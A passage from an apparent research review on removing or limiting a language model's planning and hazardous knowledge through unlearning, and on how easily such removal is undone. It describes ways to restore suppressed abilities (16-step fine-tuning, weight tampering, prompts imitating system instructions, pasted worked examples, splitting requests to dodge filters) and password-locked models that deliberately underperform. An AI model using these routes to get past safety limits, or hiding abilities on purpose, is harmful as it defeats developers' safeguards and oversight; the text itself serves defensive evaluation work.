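where $v_i$ is the neuron's activation on that query. For a neuron with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, setting $\alpha$ to 15 gives a range from 0.5 to 3.5. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, values of $\alpha$ between 15 and 20 captured all the mathematics questions and none of the programming ones. When a query falls inside the box, the program stops the model and replies "Your query is not valid."

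The model can still do mathematics, so this is a filter that uses activations instead of text. The 80% figure measures how well the filter recognises questions like those used to build it. An intruder whose request falls outside what the filter covers gets the model's full ability, and one who splits his plan into small requests may never trigger the filter.

Li and colleagues also tested two methods that interfere with the computation, and these did more damage to skills the model was meant to keep. When a neuron's activation looks typical of the unwanted skill, the first method shifts it towards the neuron's usual range for a skill worth keeping. This worked for some languages, but making the model forget German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also weakened other languages. The second method, from earlier research, deletes the neurons most important to the unwanted skill. When the aim was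 to remove programming and keep mathematics, deleting as few as 0.01% of neurons made the model write nonsense.

The researchers acknowledge that a method like theirs can only remove what a dataset captures, and that separating two skills that depend closely on each other requires more detailed analysis. The company faces both problems because it wants to remove long planning but keep short reasoning.

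### Removing hazardous knowledge with LOCUS

In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) changed model weights and then tried to reverse the change. Their three-stage method, LOCUS, targets knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, as measured by a multiple-choice test called WMDP.

In the first stage, the researchers find where the model uses the knowledge. They match each hazardous prompt with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same format, then patch activations between the two, as in the knock-out experiments, to see which parts of the network affect the right answer's score. Within those parts, they mark the 1% of weights with the most influence.

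The second stage finds the directions in the activations that carry the knowledge. For each pair of prompts, the researchers subtract the harmless activations from the hazardous ones. In one analysis, eight directions accounted for about 76% of the variation in these differences. They take out any overlap with directions that ordinary tasks use, collect the rest in a matrix $Q$, and edit each selected weight matrix:

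$$W' = W\,(I - \lambda\, QQ^{\top})$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the layer's output does not depend on the part of its input along $Q$. This is the same projection used in steering, but built into the weights and applied to several directions at once.

In the third stage, 100 steps of training on only the marked weights make the hazardous answers even less likely. The researchers also remove the component of each step that would most affect the retained examples.

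On Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its general performance. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered accuracy to a similar 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. Two smaller models ended at 39.9% and 40.7% and kept about 95%. The edit mainly affected the subject it targeted. Removing biology from Qwen3-8B lowered its biology score from 64.8% to 37.8%, while its cybersecurity score fell by only half a point.

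Since guessing gives 25%, Qwen3-8B started 37 points above guessing and finished 14 points above it. More than a third of its advantage survived.

Das and Roy then fine-tuned the edited models on 100 biology questions they had held back. The table shows accuracy on the biology test.

| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | 25 steps of fine-tuning | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
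| Qwen3-8B, LOCUS | 64.8% | 37.8% | 44.5% | 51.2% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, gradient ascent | 64.8% | 38.9% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B, LOCUS | 60.9% | 39.0% | 44.2% | 49.8% | 55.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, LOCUS | 58.6% | 39.8% | 43.9% | 48.6% | 53.8% |

After 100 steps of retraining, Qwen3-8B had regained about three quarters of what LOCUS had taken away. A hundred questions could hardly teach that much biology to a model that knew none, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. LOCUS did slow recovery, since gradient ascent lost nearly all its effect in the same number of steps. Das and Roy therefore claim that LOCUS makes knowledge harder to recover, not that it deletes it permanently. When they steered the activations instead of retraining, LOCUS again resisted recovery better than other methods but failed under strong steering.

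LOCUS removes knowledge of a subject, and it would be harder to apply to planning. Das and Roy found an overlap of 0.19 to 0.32 between the hazardous directions and those that ordinary tasks use, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Reasoning probably overlaps much more, because so many ordinary tasks need it. The step that protects ordinary tasks would then leave in place most of the directions the developer wants to remove.

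### Training away a direction linked to step-by-step reasoning

*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to removing reasoning itself. It studies what else changes when training pushes a model's activations towards or away from a chosen direction during unlearning. One direction represents the difference between a plain mathematics question and the same question in a prompt that calls for a chain of thought. Another represents the difference made by five worked examples.

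To remove a direction, the method trains the weights so that activations on the forget examples match those that steering would produce by projecting the direction out. The retention loss keeps activations on encyclopaedia text where they were. The forget examples concern biology and cybersecurity, but the largest effect was on school mathematics (GSM8K). MMLU is the general academic exam.

| Model | Direction removed | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
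|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chain of thought | 36.4% | 1.3% | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Five worked examples | 81.8% | 1.4% | 71.8% | 57.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | Chain of thought | 18.8% | 3.3% | 58.4% | 53.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | Five worked examples | 34.2% | 23.9% | 58.4% | 50.5% |

Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly all its mathematical ability but at most about a quarter of its MMLU score, which stayed well above the 25% expected from guessing. Ignoring the prompt would not fully explain the loss in mathematics, because the original model scored 10.1% on plain questions with no chain of thought or examples. Removing a random direction barely changed either score, although the mathematics control used only plain questions. Part of the MMLU drop may have been intended, since the same training aimed to remove knowledge of biology and computing.

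This is the best evidence so far that training can greatly reduce reasoning while leaving other abilities partly intact. But the training also destroyed the short reasoning that the company wants to keep, because school mathematics problems, like the router question, take a handful of dependent steps. The scores don't show whether the model's answers remained readable, or whether it could still summarise a contract. Dang and colleagues also accept that their method may only mask what it targets.

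### Subtracting a reasoning vector

Subtracting the changes that post-training made to a model's weights might also remove the reasoning it added. The difference between a model's weights before and after training on a task is a *task vector*. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) describes how to forget a task by subtracting a multiple of its vector:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}, \qquad \theta' = \theta - \alpha\tau$$

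*Reasoning Vectors* (2025) applies this to reasoning. Its vector is the difference between two models trained on the same data, one of them with reinforcement learning that rewards good reasoning. Subtracting one model from the other should roughly cancel what both learned from the data. The paper presents subtracting the vector as a way to suppress chains of thought, but its main purpose is to improve other models by adding the vector. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) also adds a vector, computed as the post-trained weights minus the pretrained ones.

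Subtracting the whole vector from the model it came from gives exactly the earlier model. The developer already has that model, so subtraction is useful only if the developer applies it to a different model or scales the vector first. The earlier model may also still reason well. *ReasonAny* (2026) reports that adding part of a reasoning vector to Qwen2.5-7B brought its GSM8K score to 83.2%, but Dang and colleagues measured 81.8% for Qwen2.5-7B without the vector, using five worked examples in the prompt. The two papers may have tested the model differently, but the vector seems mainly to bring out an ability the model already had, which a customer could also bring out by typing five examples.

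The experiment in *ReasonAny* gives one reason to think subtraction could be selective. The researchers ranked the weights by gradient, which measures how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in each weight. Adding the vector only at the 10% of weights with the lowest gradients produced the score of 83.2%, and using a smaller share of weights still gave 70.8%. Adding it at the weights with the highest gradients made performance collapse. If the changes that matter for reasoning are mostly in weights that have little effect on the rest of the model, a developer might be able to subtract them with little damage to other abilities. However, the experiment only tested adding the vector, and subtracting it could have different effects.

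Reasoning would be unusually easy to recover, because anyone with the limited model's weights can add the vector back without training, and can compute a similar vector from a published pair of compatible models.

### When unlearning facts destroys reasoning

Some researchers have badly damaged a model's reasoning by accident while trying to make it forget facts. The models they work with write long chains of thought, so a forgotten fact must no longer appear in the chain or in the answer. In their standard test, R-TOFU, they teach a model about invented authors and then try to make it forget some of them.

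In *CiPO*, Li and colleagues used a model with 8 billion weights and compared several methods of removing 1% of this material.

| Method | GSM8K | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.7% | 51.9% | 52 |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 23.8% | 4,154 |
| NPO (trains against the old answers) | 0% | 23.7% | 883 |
| Training to reason towards "I don't know" | 0% | 23.4% | 484 |
| R²MU | 49.2% | 37.0% | 185 |
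| CiPO | 56.2% | 51.4% | 28 |

The first three methods reduced mathematics scores to zero, but they also reduced MMLU scores to the level of guessing and made the models far worse at predicting ordinary text. This damage is much too general for a limiter, because it prevents harmless tasks such as explaining a bill as well as harmful ones such as planning an intrusion.

This damage may not be specific to unlearning. The benchmark comes with a model that has already learned about the invented authors. Li and colleagues found that, before any unlearning, this model could answer questions about the authors but scored zero on GSM8K and 23.6% on MMLU, with a perplexity of 603. Ordinary fine-tuning had apparently destroyed its other abilities, so they trained their own starting model for the comparison.

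R²MU is more selective. It pushes the activations of unwanted reasoning steps towards random vectors, and its retention loss includes worked mathematics. The model kept most of its GSM8K score in the table above. But when *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) tested R²MU on questions about authors the model had been trained to forget, reasoning collapsed in 95% to 100% of cases. The model repeated fragments, never marked the end of its thinking and gave no answer. A combined measure of its performance on retained authors, real authors and general facts fell from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585.

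The two studies suggest that R²MU disrupts reasoning on one subject while preserving much of it elsewhere. A developer could try putting questions about network intrusion in the forget set. The model might then respond incoherently when someone asks for an attack plan but still answer the router question. Because this would limit reasoning by topic, an intruder might get around it by disguising the topic or describing the problem in abstract terms. R²MU also considerably reduces general performance, and a customer who asks an innocent question about network security could get an incoherent answer.

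CiPO avoids the collapse by having the original model write a coherent alternative chain of thought that leads to a changed answer, then training the model to prefer this chain to its current one. The method removed less of the unwanted material than gradient ascent did, but it kept most of the model's mathematical ability. Training can therefore change a reasoning model's knowledge without destroying its reasoning.

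REDaCT, the alternative that Maccoby and Wang propose, does not change the model's weights. A small classifier checks each sentence of the chain of thought. When it detects material the model is meant to forget, the program cuts the chain there, inserts a learned vector and lets the model continue, which leads to a polite refusal. Reasoning never collapsed on questions taken directly from the forget set, and general performance stayed between 0.771 and 0.786. On indirect questions, which each draw on several related facts, reasoning collapsed in about 7% of cases for the smallest group of authors to be forgotten and never for the two larger groups. Like the activation filter of Li, Sun and Weng, REDaCT gets much of its selectivity from detecting unwanted requests or text, and it leaves the underlying ability in place.

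### Building a model so that reasoning can come out

A developer who controls training from the start can try to keep an ability in one place. *Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by choosing which weights each example may change. In general form, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on training example $x$, and $m(x)$ is a list of ones and zeros, one for each weight. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a zero in $m(x)$ leaves the corresponding weight unchanged. For a text that contains a long plan, $m(x)$ could be one only for the weights in a special module. The rest of the network would then learn nothing directly from that text, and the developer could later delete the module.

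UNDO, a method that Lee and colleagues published in 2025, starts from a finished model. The developer first suppresses the unwanted ability by ordinary unlearning, then copies the unlearned model and partly corrupts the copy's weights with random noise. Next, the developer trains the copy to imitate the uncorrupted model's outputs, a process called *distillation*. The noise should damage whatever is left of the suppressed ability, while the training repairs mainly the abilities that appear in those outputs. The copy still inherits part of the old weights, so too little noise could leave traces of the ability. With enough noise, the method would come closer to removing the ability than unlearning alone does.

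Distillation can be only as thorough as the unlearning before it. After LOCUS, Qwen3-8B still answered hazardous questions well above chance, and a copy trained on those answers would learn from them. Lee and colleagues tested their method on arithmetic, where a developer can easily check whether the model still shows the unwanted ability. Planning is harder to check because parts of a plan can appear in almost any text. Merullo and colleagues found that arithmetic can fail while logic survives, so success in removing one is weak evidence about the other.

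Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes combining the two methods. A provider would unlearn several categories of sensitive knowledge, such as virology, and distil the result into a new model with a small expert module for each category. During distillation, examples from a category would change only that category's module. The model would activate the virology module when a question called for it, and a separate program would then check whether the user had permission. An attacker who avoided the check by keeping the module from activating would also lose the knowledge in it. Wybitul describes the method as entirely theoretical.

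A planning module would suit the broadband company. The provider could give the company the model without the module, and give the full version to programmers who need long plans. But the provider would first have to decide which training examples count as planning. Texts about virology are fairly easy to recognise, whereas recipes, novels, legal arguments and repair manuals all contain plans of some length. The shared weights will learn to plan from any examples the provider fails to label, but if it labels too many, they will get no training on questions like the one about the router.

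The module would also have to contain the ability to reason, not just the habit of using it. Reasoning vectors already work somewhat like a removable module, since a provider can add one to a model or leave it out. But Qwen2.5-7B does well on school mathematics without one when given a few examples, which suggests that leaving out the vector does not remove the ability.

Wybitul also considers training separate models with different abilities, which would be robust because the missing knowledge would not be in the weights. He rejects this as impractical because a provider might have to maintain dozens of versions to cover every category of knowledge. Limiting planning would take only two models, one with long plans in its training data and one without. A removable planning module is therefore worth building only if it costs less than a second training run.

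## How easily the removed ability comes back

Every method so far, except training a second model without long plans, alters a model that can already plan. If the weights become public, or if the provider lets customers fine-tune the model, its safety depends on how much data and computing someone needs to bring the planning back. Researchers have measured this mainly for facts removed from models with a few billion weights, where very little retraining is usually enough to restore the facts, and restoring reasoning probably takes even less.

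### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a test that separates hidden knowledge from removed knowledge. They begin with a definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact from a model, the weights should look the same, apart from chance, as they would if the year had been 1949. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning process. Removal then means that the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero:

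$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

Nobody can directly check whether unlearning has removed facts from a model's weights, since that would require training many models on different versions of history. Deeb and Roger estimate it instead by making a model unlearn a set of facts, retraining it on four fifths of them, and testing it on the remaining fifth. They choose the facts so that none helps with guessing another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help a model guess when Pac-Man came out. If the retrained model knows that Pac-Man came out in 1980, the date must still have been in its weights, and retraining only got the model to start answering again. The retraining data did not contain the date, and the model could not have worked it out the way some models worked out unlearned algorithms.

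Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent with a retention loss, representation misdirection (RMU), and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on other material fell by at most 5%. The facts came from three sets that the model had learned in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, academic exam questions, and questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Retraining used 628 facts and the test used 157 others. The researchers then calculated

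$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. This slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing already scores 25% on four-option questions. For example, if the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained 80% of the original's advantage over guessing, which is still most of it.

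Even when the researchers applied RMU so aggressively that accuracy on retained material dropped to 25%, retraining restored much of the model's knowledge of dates. The need to protect other abilities therefore doesn't explain why the facts survived.

### The corrected result for invented birthdays

Deeb and Roger also used a fourth set, of random names paired with random birth years, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. An early version of the paper reported that these facts came back too. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, the researchers found that some names appeared more than once with different years. Once they removed the duplicates, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing would give a similar rate if the original model knew nearly all the birth years, so these two methods may have removed most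 of the information.

The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes, which later training can easily reverse. If so, tests on recently taught material, such as the invented authors used in many unlearning studies, will overstate how durable unlearning is for anything learned in pretraining. A model's reasoning probably comes from both stages. Further training might erase the part added in post-training, as it erased the birthdays, but leave the part from pretraining.

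The test doesn't work for reasoning, because it depends on facts that are independent of one another. Deeb and Roger give this as the reason it cannot assess a skill such as coding. Suppose the broadband company's provider retrained its limited model on 628 planning problems and found that it could solve 157 new ones. The training might have uncovered an old ability or taught a new one. To tell which, the provider would have to use the same 628 problems to train a similar model that had never been able to plan. The restoration-cost standard is based on this comparison.

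### Sixteen training steps

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how little retraining restores a removed ability. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology, then tried to restore the knowledge by prompting the model and by tampering with its weights or activations. The table shows accuracy on the biology test for the original model and six of the methods, using the most successful prompt and the most successful tampering for each. The last column rates the quality of the model's long answers from 0 to 1, before any attack.

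| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering | Quality of long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
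| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

All the fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples restored more than 25 percentage points. Only TAR, which is designed to resist tampering, mostly prevented this recovery, but the model's long answers were so poor that the company could not have used it. A model that has lost its fluency is also easier to protect because there is less left to recover.

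These figures allow a rough comparison with learning from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of their models' pretraining text, so the models never learned it. Those models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. If steps in the two studies were equivalent, restoring the suppressed knowledge would take less than a six-hundredth of the steps needed to teach it. The two studies used different models and training data, so the true ratio could differ a good deal, but it is very unlikely to be near one.

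### What the retraining data has to contain

Someone trying to restore an ability may not have the examples the developer used to suppress it. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that retraining is effective when the attacker has those examples, and that indirect substitutes recover far less. A model can look robust when the attacker trains it only on material it was supposed to keep, yet return most of the forgotten content once the attacker also has the forgotten material.

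The substitute samples may not need to be very close, however. Dang and colleagues, whose training nearly eliminated one model's ability to do school mathematics, found that retraining on a small number of related samples fully restored forgotten hazardous knowledge, while unrelated samples did not. Biology samples also restored cybersecurity knowledge, and cybersecurity samples restored biology knowledge. Biology texts could hardly have taught the model cybersecurity, so that knowledge must have survived in the weights, and the retraining must have undone something that suppressed both subjects.

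Harmless training data can have the same effect. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content when fine-tuned on benign text, and attributes this largely to shared syntax. If a provider lets the broadband company fine-tune its model on old customer-service conversations, the company might unintentionally weaken the limit, because many of those conversations work through a fault step by step, in the same form as a worked solution.

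Some apparent recovery is new learning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) objects that common tests add information to the model, so the results can't separate what it still knew from what the test taught it. The objection applies to experiments that retrain a model on the forgotten facts. *BLADE* (2026), for instance, describes an unlearning method that left almost no detectable leakage about invented authors but did worse when the researchers fine-tuned the model on those same authors, which would teach any model something about them. The objection has little force against Deeb and Roger, whose test facts were independent of the training facts, or against cases where retraining on one subject restores knowledge of another.

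One way to tell whether unlearning has removed an ability or only hidden it is to compare the unlearned model with one retrained from the start without the unwanted data. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison for a method that resisted relearning better than gradient ascent and two other older methods. The method still fell short of the retrained model, so the removal was only partial. LOCUS also slowed recovery without preventing it.

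### What remains inside an unlearned model

Researchers can also look for suppressed knowledge without retraining anything. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined published models that had unlearned cybersecurity and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports that some of the 23 models scored close to guessing when they had to choose between the letters A to D. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had been able to answer before unlearning.

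According to 新智元, the methods hid the knowledge in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggered a disturbance that scrambled the later computation. In others, including those unlearned with gradient ascent and TAR, the answer seemed to form partway through the layers and then disappear near the output. In a few models, the change was so concentrated that restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons moved some of the right answers back to first place.

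A limiter on planning would have a serious flaw if it only kept plans out of the model's output. The model could still work out the next stage of a plan in its middle layers, even though its answers looked harmless. A small change near the output might then be enough for the plan to appear in its answers.

### Recovery through prompts alone

A customer who can only type prompts has to rely on their wording to bring a removed ability back. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested how well this works in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). They taught a Llama model with 3 billion weights about 200 invented authors, then used four fine-tuning methods to make it forget two of them. Three of the methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on the standard statistical measure, which compares an unlearned model with one that never learned about those two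 authors.

A second language model then wrote prompts for 40 questions about the two authors, in eight styles, and rewrote the ones that failed. A third model judged how much of the right answer each reply revealed. Averaged over the eight styles, between 72.8% and 84.3% of replies counted as leaks, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. The styles differed considerably:

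- Prompts that invoked authority or imitated system instructions succeeded about 87% of the time.
- Rewording alone succeeded about 70% of the time.
- Multiple-choice versions succeeded in 45% to 70% of cases.

These percentages probably overstate how much the models remembered. One of the recovered facts was that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti came from Kuwait City, which a model could guess from his name. A reply counted as a leak if it scored above 0.2 out of 1, and a human checker agreed with the verdict in only seven of ten cases. In two of the other three, the model had given a plausible but wrong answer. Correcting for guesses would require the leak rate of a model that never learned about the authors. The best of the four methods would have removed about half of the leakage above that rate if the rate were 60%, but less than a fifth if it were 10%.

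Che and colleagues found much less recovery through prompts. Their best prompt attack gained between 1 and 14 points on the biology test, while tampering gained more than 30 against the removal methods that kept the model usable. The two studies used different models, facts and scoring, so the disagreement is hard to resolve. Both give a provider reason to test many styles of prompt, because a model that resists one may fail against another.

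### Why reasoning may be cheaper to restore

Text for retraining a model to reason is easy to get, because textbooks contain worked solutions to all kinds of problems and any reasoning model can write thousands more. Restoring deleted information about pathogens, by contrast, requires text about pathogens, and the best text may be hard to get.

Few training examples are needed. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on 1,000 questions with long solutions written by one of Google's reasoning models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. It raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 8 of 30 problems to 15, or 17 when the researchers also made the model keep thinking after it tried to stop. They had selected the 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000. Training on the whole pool took over 50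 times as much computing, and the resulting model solved only one more problem than the model trained on the 1,000.

The change to the weights can also be small. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) froze all of a model's weights and trained only one added vector per layer, much like a learned steering vector. In a model with 8 billion weights, these vectors contained about 130,000 numbers, or 0.0016% of the total. Accuracy on mathematics matched that of models in which reinforcement learning had changed every weight. Training still took substantial computing, because the model had to make many attempts at each problem. But if an addition this small can switch on good reasoning, an equally small one might undo a limiter.

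One explanation is that pretraining has already taught the model the steps of reasoning. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff and colleagues steered pretrained models towards particular habits, such as checking a result, at the moments when a reasoning model would have used them. This closed up to 91% of the gap in mathematics scores between the pretrained and reasoning models, with no change to the weights and with steering on only about 12% of tokens. The pretrained models could already perform the steps but relied on the reasoning model for when to use them, so they were not reasoning well unaided.

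Evidence from repeated attempts points the same way. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues gave pretrained models and their reinforcement-trained versions many tries at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

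$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a success probability of $p = 0.02$ per try usually fails on a single try, but it has a 99% chance of at least one success in 256 tries. The trained models did better than the pretrained models with one try. With enough tries, the pretrained models caught up and often solved more problems, so the training had mainly made the models more likely to produce solutions that the pretrained models could already find.

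Not everyone accepts this as a general account. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, reports that much longer reinforcement learning let a model solve some kinds of puzzle that the pretrained version never solved, even over many attempts. Post-training can therefore add abilities if it continues long enough. The evidence that a few examples are enough to teach reasoning also comes largely from mathematics, where problems are short and answers are easy to check. Teaching a model to carry out a forty-step intrusion, with tools and unexpected failures, may well take more than 1,000 examples.

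A developer could fairly easily undo the post-training, but someone else could replace it in an afternoon. A lasting limit would have to remove the reasoning steps learned in pretraining, and Deeb and Roger found that unlearning failed to remove pretrained knowledge. Even real removal might not help for long, since a fluent model may need few examples to learn to plan again.

None of these teaching studies began with a model whose reasoning someone had deliberately removed. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already solved 8 of the competition problems, and its developer had pretrained it on up to 18 trillion tokens. If a limiter damaged the underlying steps, restoring reasoning might take well over 1,000 examples. Researchers could test this by training a limited model and a small model that had never reasoned well on the *s1* examples, then comparing how fast each improved.

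### Models that hide an ability behind a password

The closest experiments to that one involve models that hide their reasoning on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The models solved mathematics problems or wrote working programs when given the password, and otherwise answered as poorly as the weaker model would.

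The researchers then tried to restore full performance without using the password. Fine-tuning on a few good solutions was often enough. Unlocking one skill also tended to unlock others, including some locked with a different password. When they had no solutions to train on and could only grade the model's attempts, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

These results concern the abilities that the broadband company wants to limit, and they suggest that someone could restore planning by training the model on something harmless, such as school mathematics. But a password-locked model has to keep its ability intact for whoever holds the password, so the results show how little training it takes to restore an undamaged ability. A limiter that did some real damage should take more training to reverse.

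Later work made the hidden ability harder to recover. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues trained models whose activations were scrambled without the password. Prompting could still bring out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, which required writing many interdependent tokens, only fine-tuning succeeded. Planning resembles the programming task more than the multiple-choice one, so this kind of limiter might prevent customers who can only send prompts from restoring the ability to plan, though it would fail against anyone who could retrain the model.

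### Training that anticipates retraining

A developer can try to make the ability harder to restore by simulating the attacker during unlearning. The developer trains a copy of the model to be good at the unwanted task, as an attacker would, then calculates which changes would make the copy worse at the task and applies those changes to the original model. TAR and MUDMAN both work this way, and *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents MUDMAN as an improvement on TAR.

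Sondej and colleagues hypothesize that this helps because ordinary unlearning makes the unwanted machinery dormant, and training cannot find and erase machinery that no longer affects the output. In the copy, the machinery is active again, so training can find it.

The main innovation in MUDMAN is a rule that protects other abilities. For each weight, let $g_u$ be the change that unlearning calls for and $g_r$ the change that would improve performance on ordinary text. The method applies

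$$g = \begin{cases} g_u & \text{if } g_u \text{ and } g_r \text{ have the same sign} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If unlearning would lower a weight but raising it would improve the model's performance on ordinary text, the weight stays unchanged. This rule avoids much of the damage that most methods let unlearning do and then try to repair.

The researchers tested MUDMAN on three models with 14 million to 1 billion weights. They tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and the ability to write Python, which makes this one of the few attempts to remove a skill durably. In hundreds of earlier small experiments with other techniques, relearning usually undid the effect at once. After a fixed amount of retraining, MUDMAN outperformed their adapted version of TAR by 40%.

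The improvement is real, but it doesn't show that the ability was removed. Sondej and colleagues measured how well the models predicted Python code, not whether their programs worked, and they retrained the models in only one way. They also suggest that the method works best on the layers that can turn neurons off, because ordinary training cannot update the connections of a neuron that is never active. If so, some of the ability might remain where one kind of retraining can't reach it. They name Deeb and Roger's test as a way to determine whether factual knowledge has been removed.

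Earlier defences give reason for caution, because a defence trained against one attack may do little against a slightly different one. Deeb and Roger recovered knowledge from a model protected by RepNoise, another method meant to resist fine-tuning, after they searched more widely for suitable training settings. They also point out that TAR's developers had found it vulnerable to a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources.

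Methods for removing facts have continued to improve. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies Deeb and Roger's retraining test to a newer method and finds that the method consistently reduces how much of the removed knowledge comes back. The paper compares models that had forgotten equally well before retraining, so that a method cannot look better merely because it started from a lower score.

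MUDMAN's protective rule could also make planning harder to remove. If answering the router question and planning an intrusion depend on the same weights, $g_u$ and $g_r$ will often have opposite signs for those weights. The rule would then leave them unchanged, and the model would keep most of its planning ability along with its customer service ability.

### Providers that keep the weights

Most of these results depend on the attacker being able to change the model, which the broadband company's customers cannot do. Che and colleagues therefore treat published models, stolen models and models with a fine-tuning service as a separate case. When representation rerouting was used, prompts alone restored only two points on the biology test, while tampering restored 40. A limiter might therefore be quite useful on a closed service even if it would be worthless on a published model.

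To keep that advantage, the provider has to control fine-tuning. It could refuse to offer fine-tuning for the limited model, or fine-tune the model for the company and repeat the planning tests on each new copy before customers can use it. Testing matters even when the company is honest, because ordinary training data can accidentally undo unlearning. The provider also has to protect the weights from theft, since a thief could restore the removed ability with 16 steps of training, at almost no cost.

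Prompts pose a particular risk for reasoning because they can contain worked examples. Five such examples brought out Qwen2.5-7B's school mathematics before any limiter was applied. If a limiter only suppresses the habit of reasoning, a customer could get around it by pasting in a few worked solutions, without training the model or having access to its weights.

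## How to measure what ability is left

A provider can't tell whether an ability has come back unless it knows how much was missing before. The usual evidence that an ability is missing is a lower score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. But a model that still has the ability may score badly because its text is garbled, because it no longer writes out its steps, or because it is deliberately underperforming. Many benchmarks also consist of short questions that hardly test planning.

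### Broken output

A model that can no longer write properly will fail a reasoning test even if it can still reason. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) studied how to shrink models by deleting the attention heads that matter least. In a side experiment, disabling one head in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights cut its accuracy on 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K from 60.4% to 2.6%. Disabling one head in a related model with 7 billion weights cut accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4%.

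Mishra draws no conclusion from this result, although it looks like an off switch for reasoning. For comparison, Mishra disabled three randomly chosen heads in the early layers, one at a time. In the smaller model, each changed accuracy by less than five points. In the larger model, two made almost no difference, and the third lowered accuracy by 45 points. If one random head in three can do that much damage, the result for the chosen head is hard to interpret. Mishra also hadn't checked whether the damaged models still wrote readable solutions. Mishra says a proper test would use 10 to 20 random heads from each group of layers and report how many answers kept a valid format.

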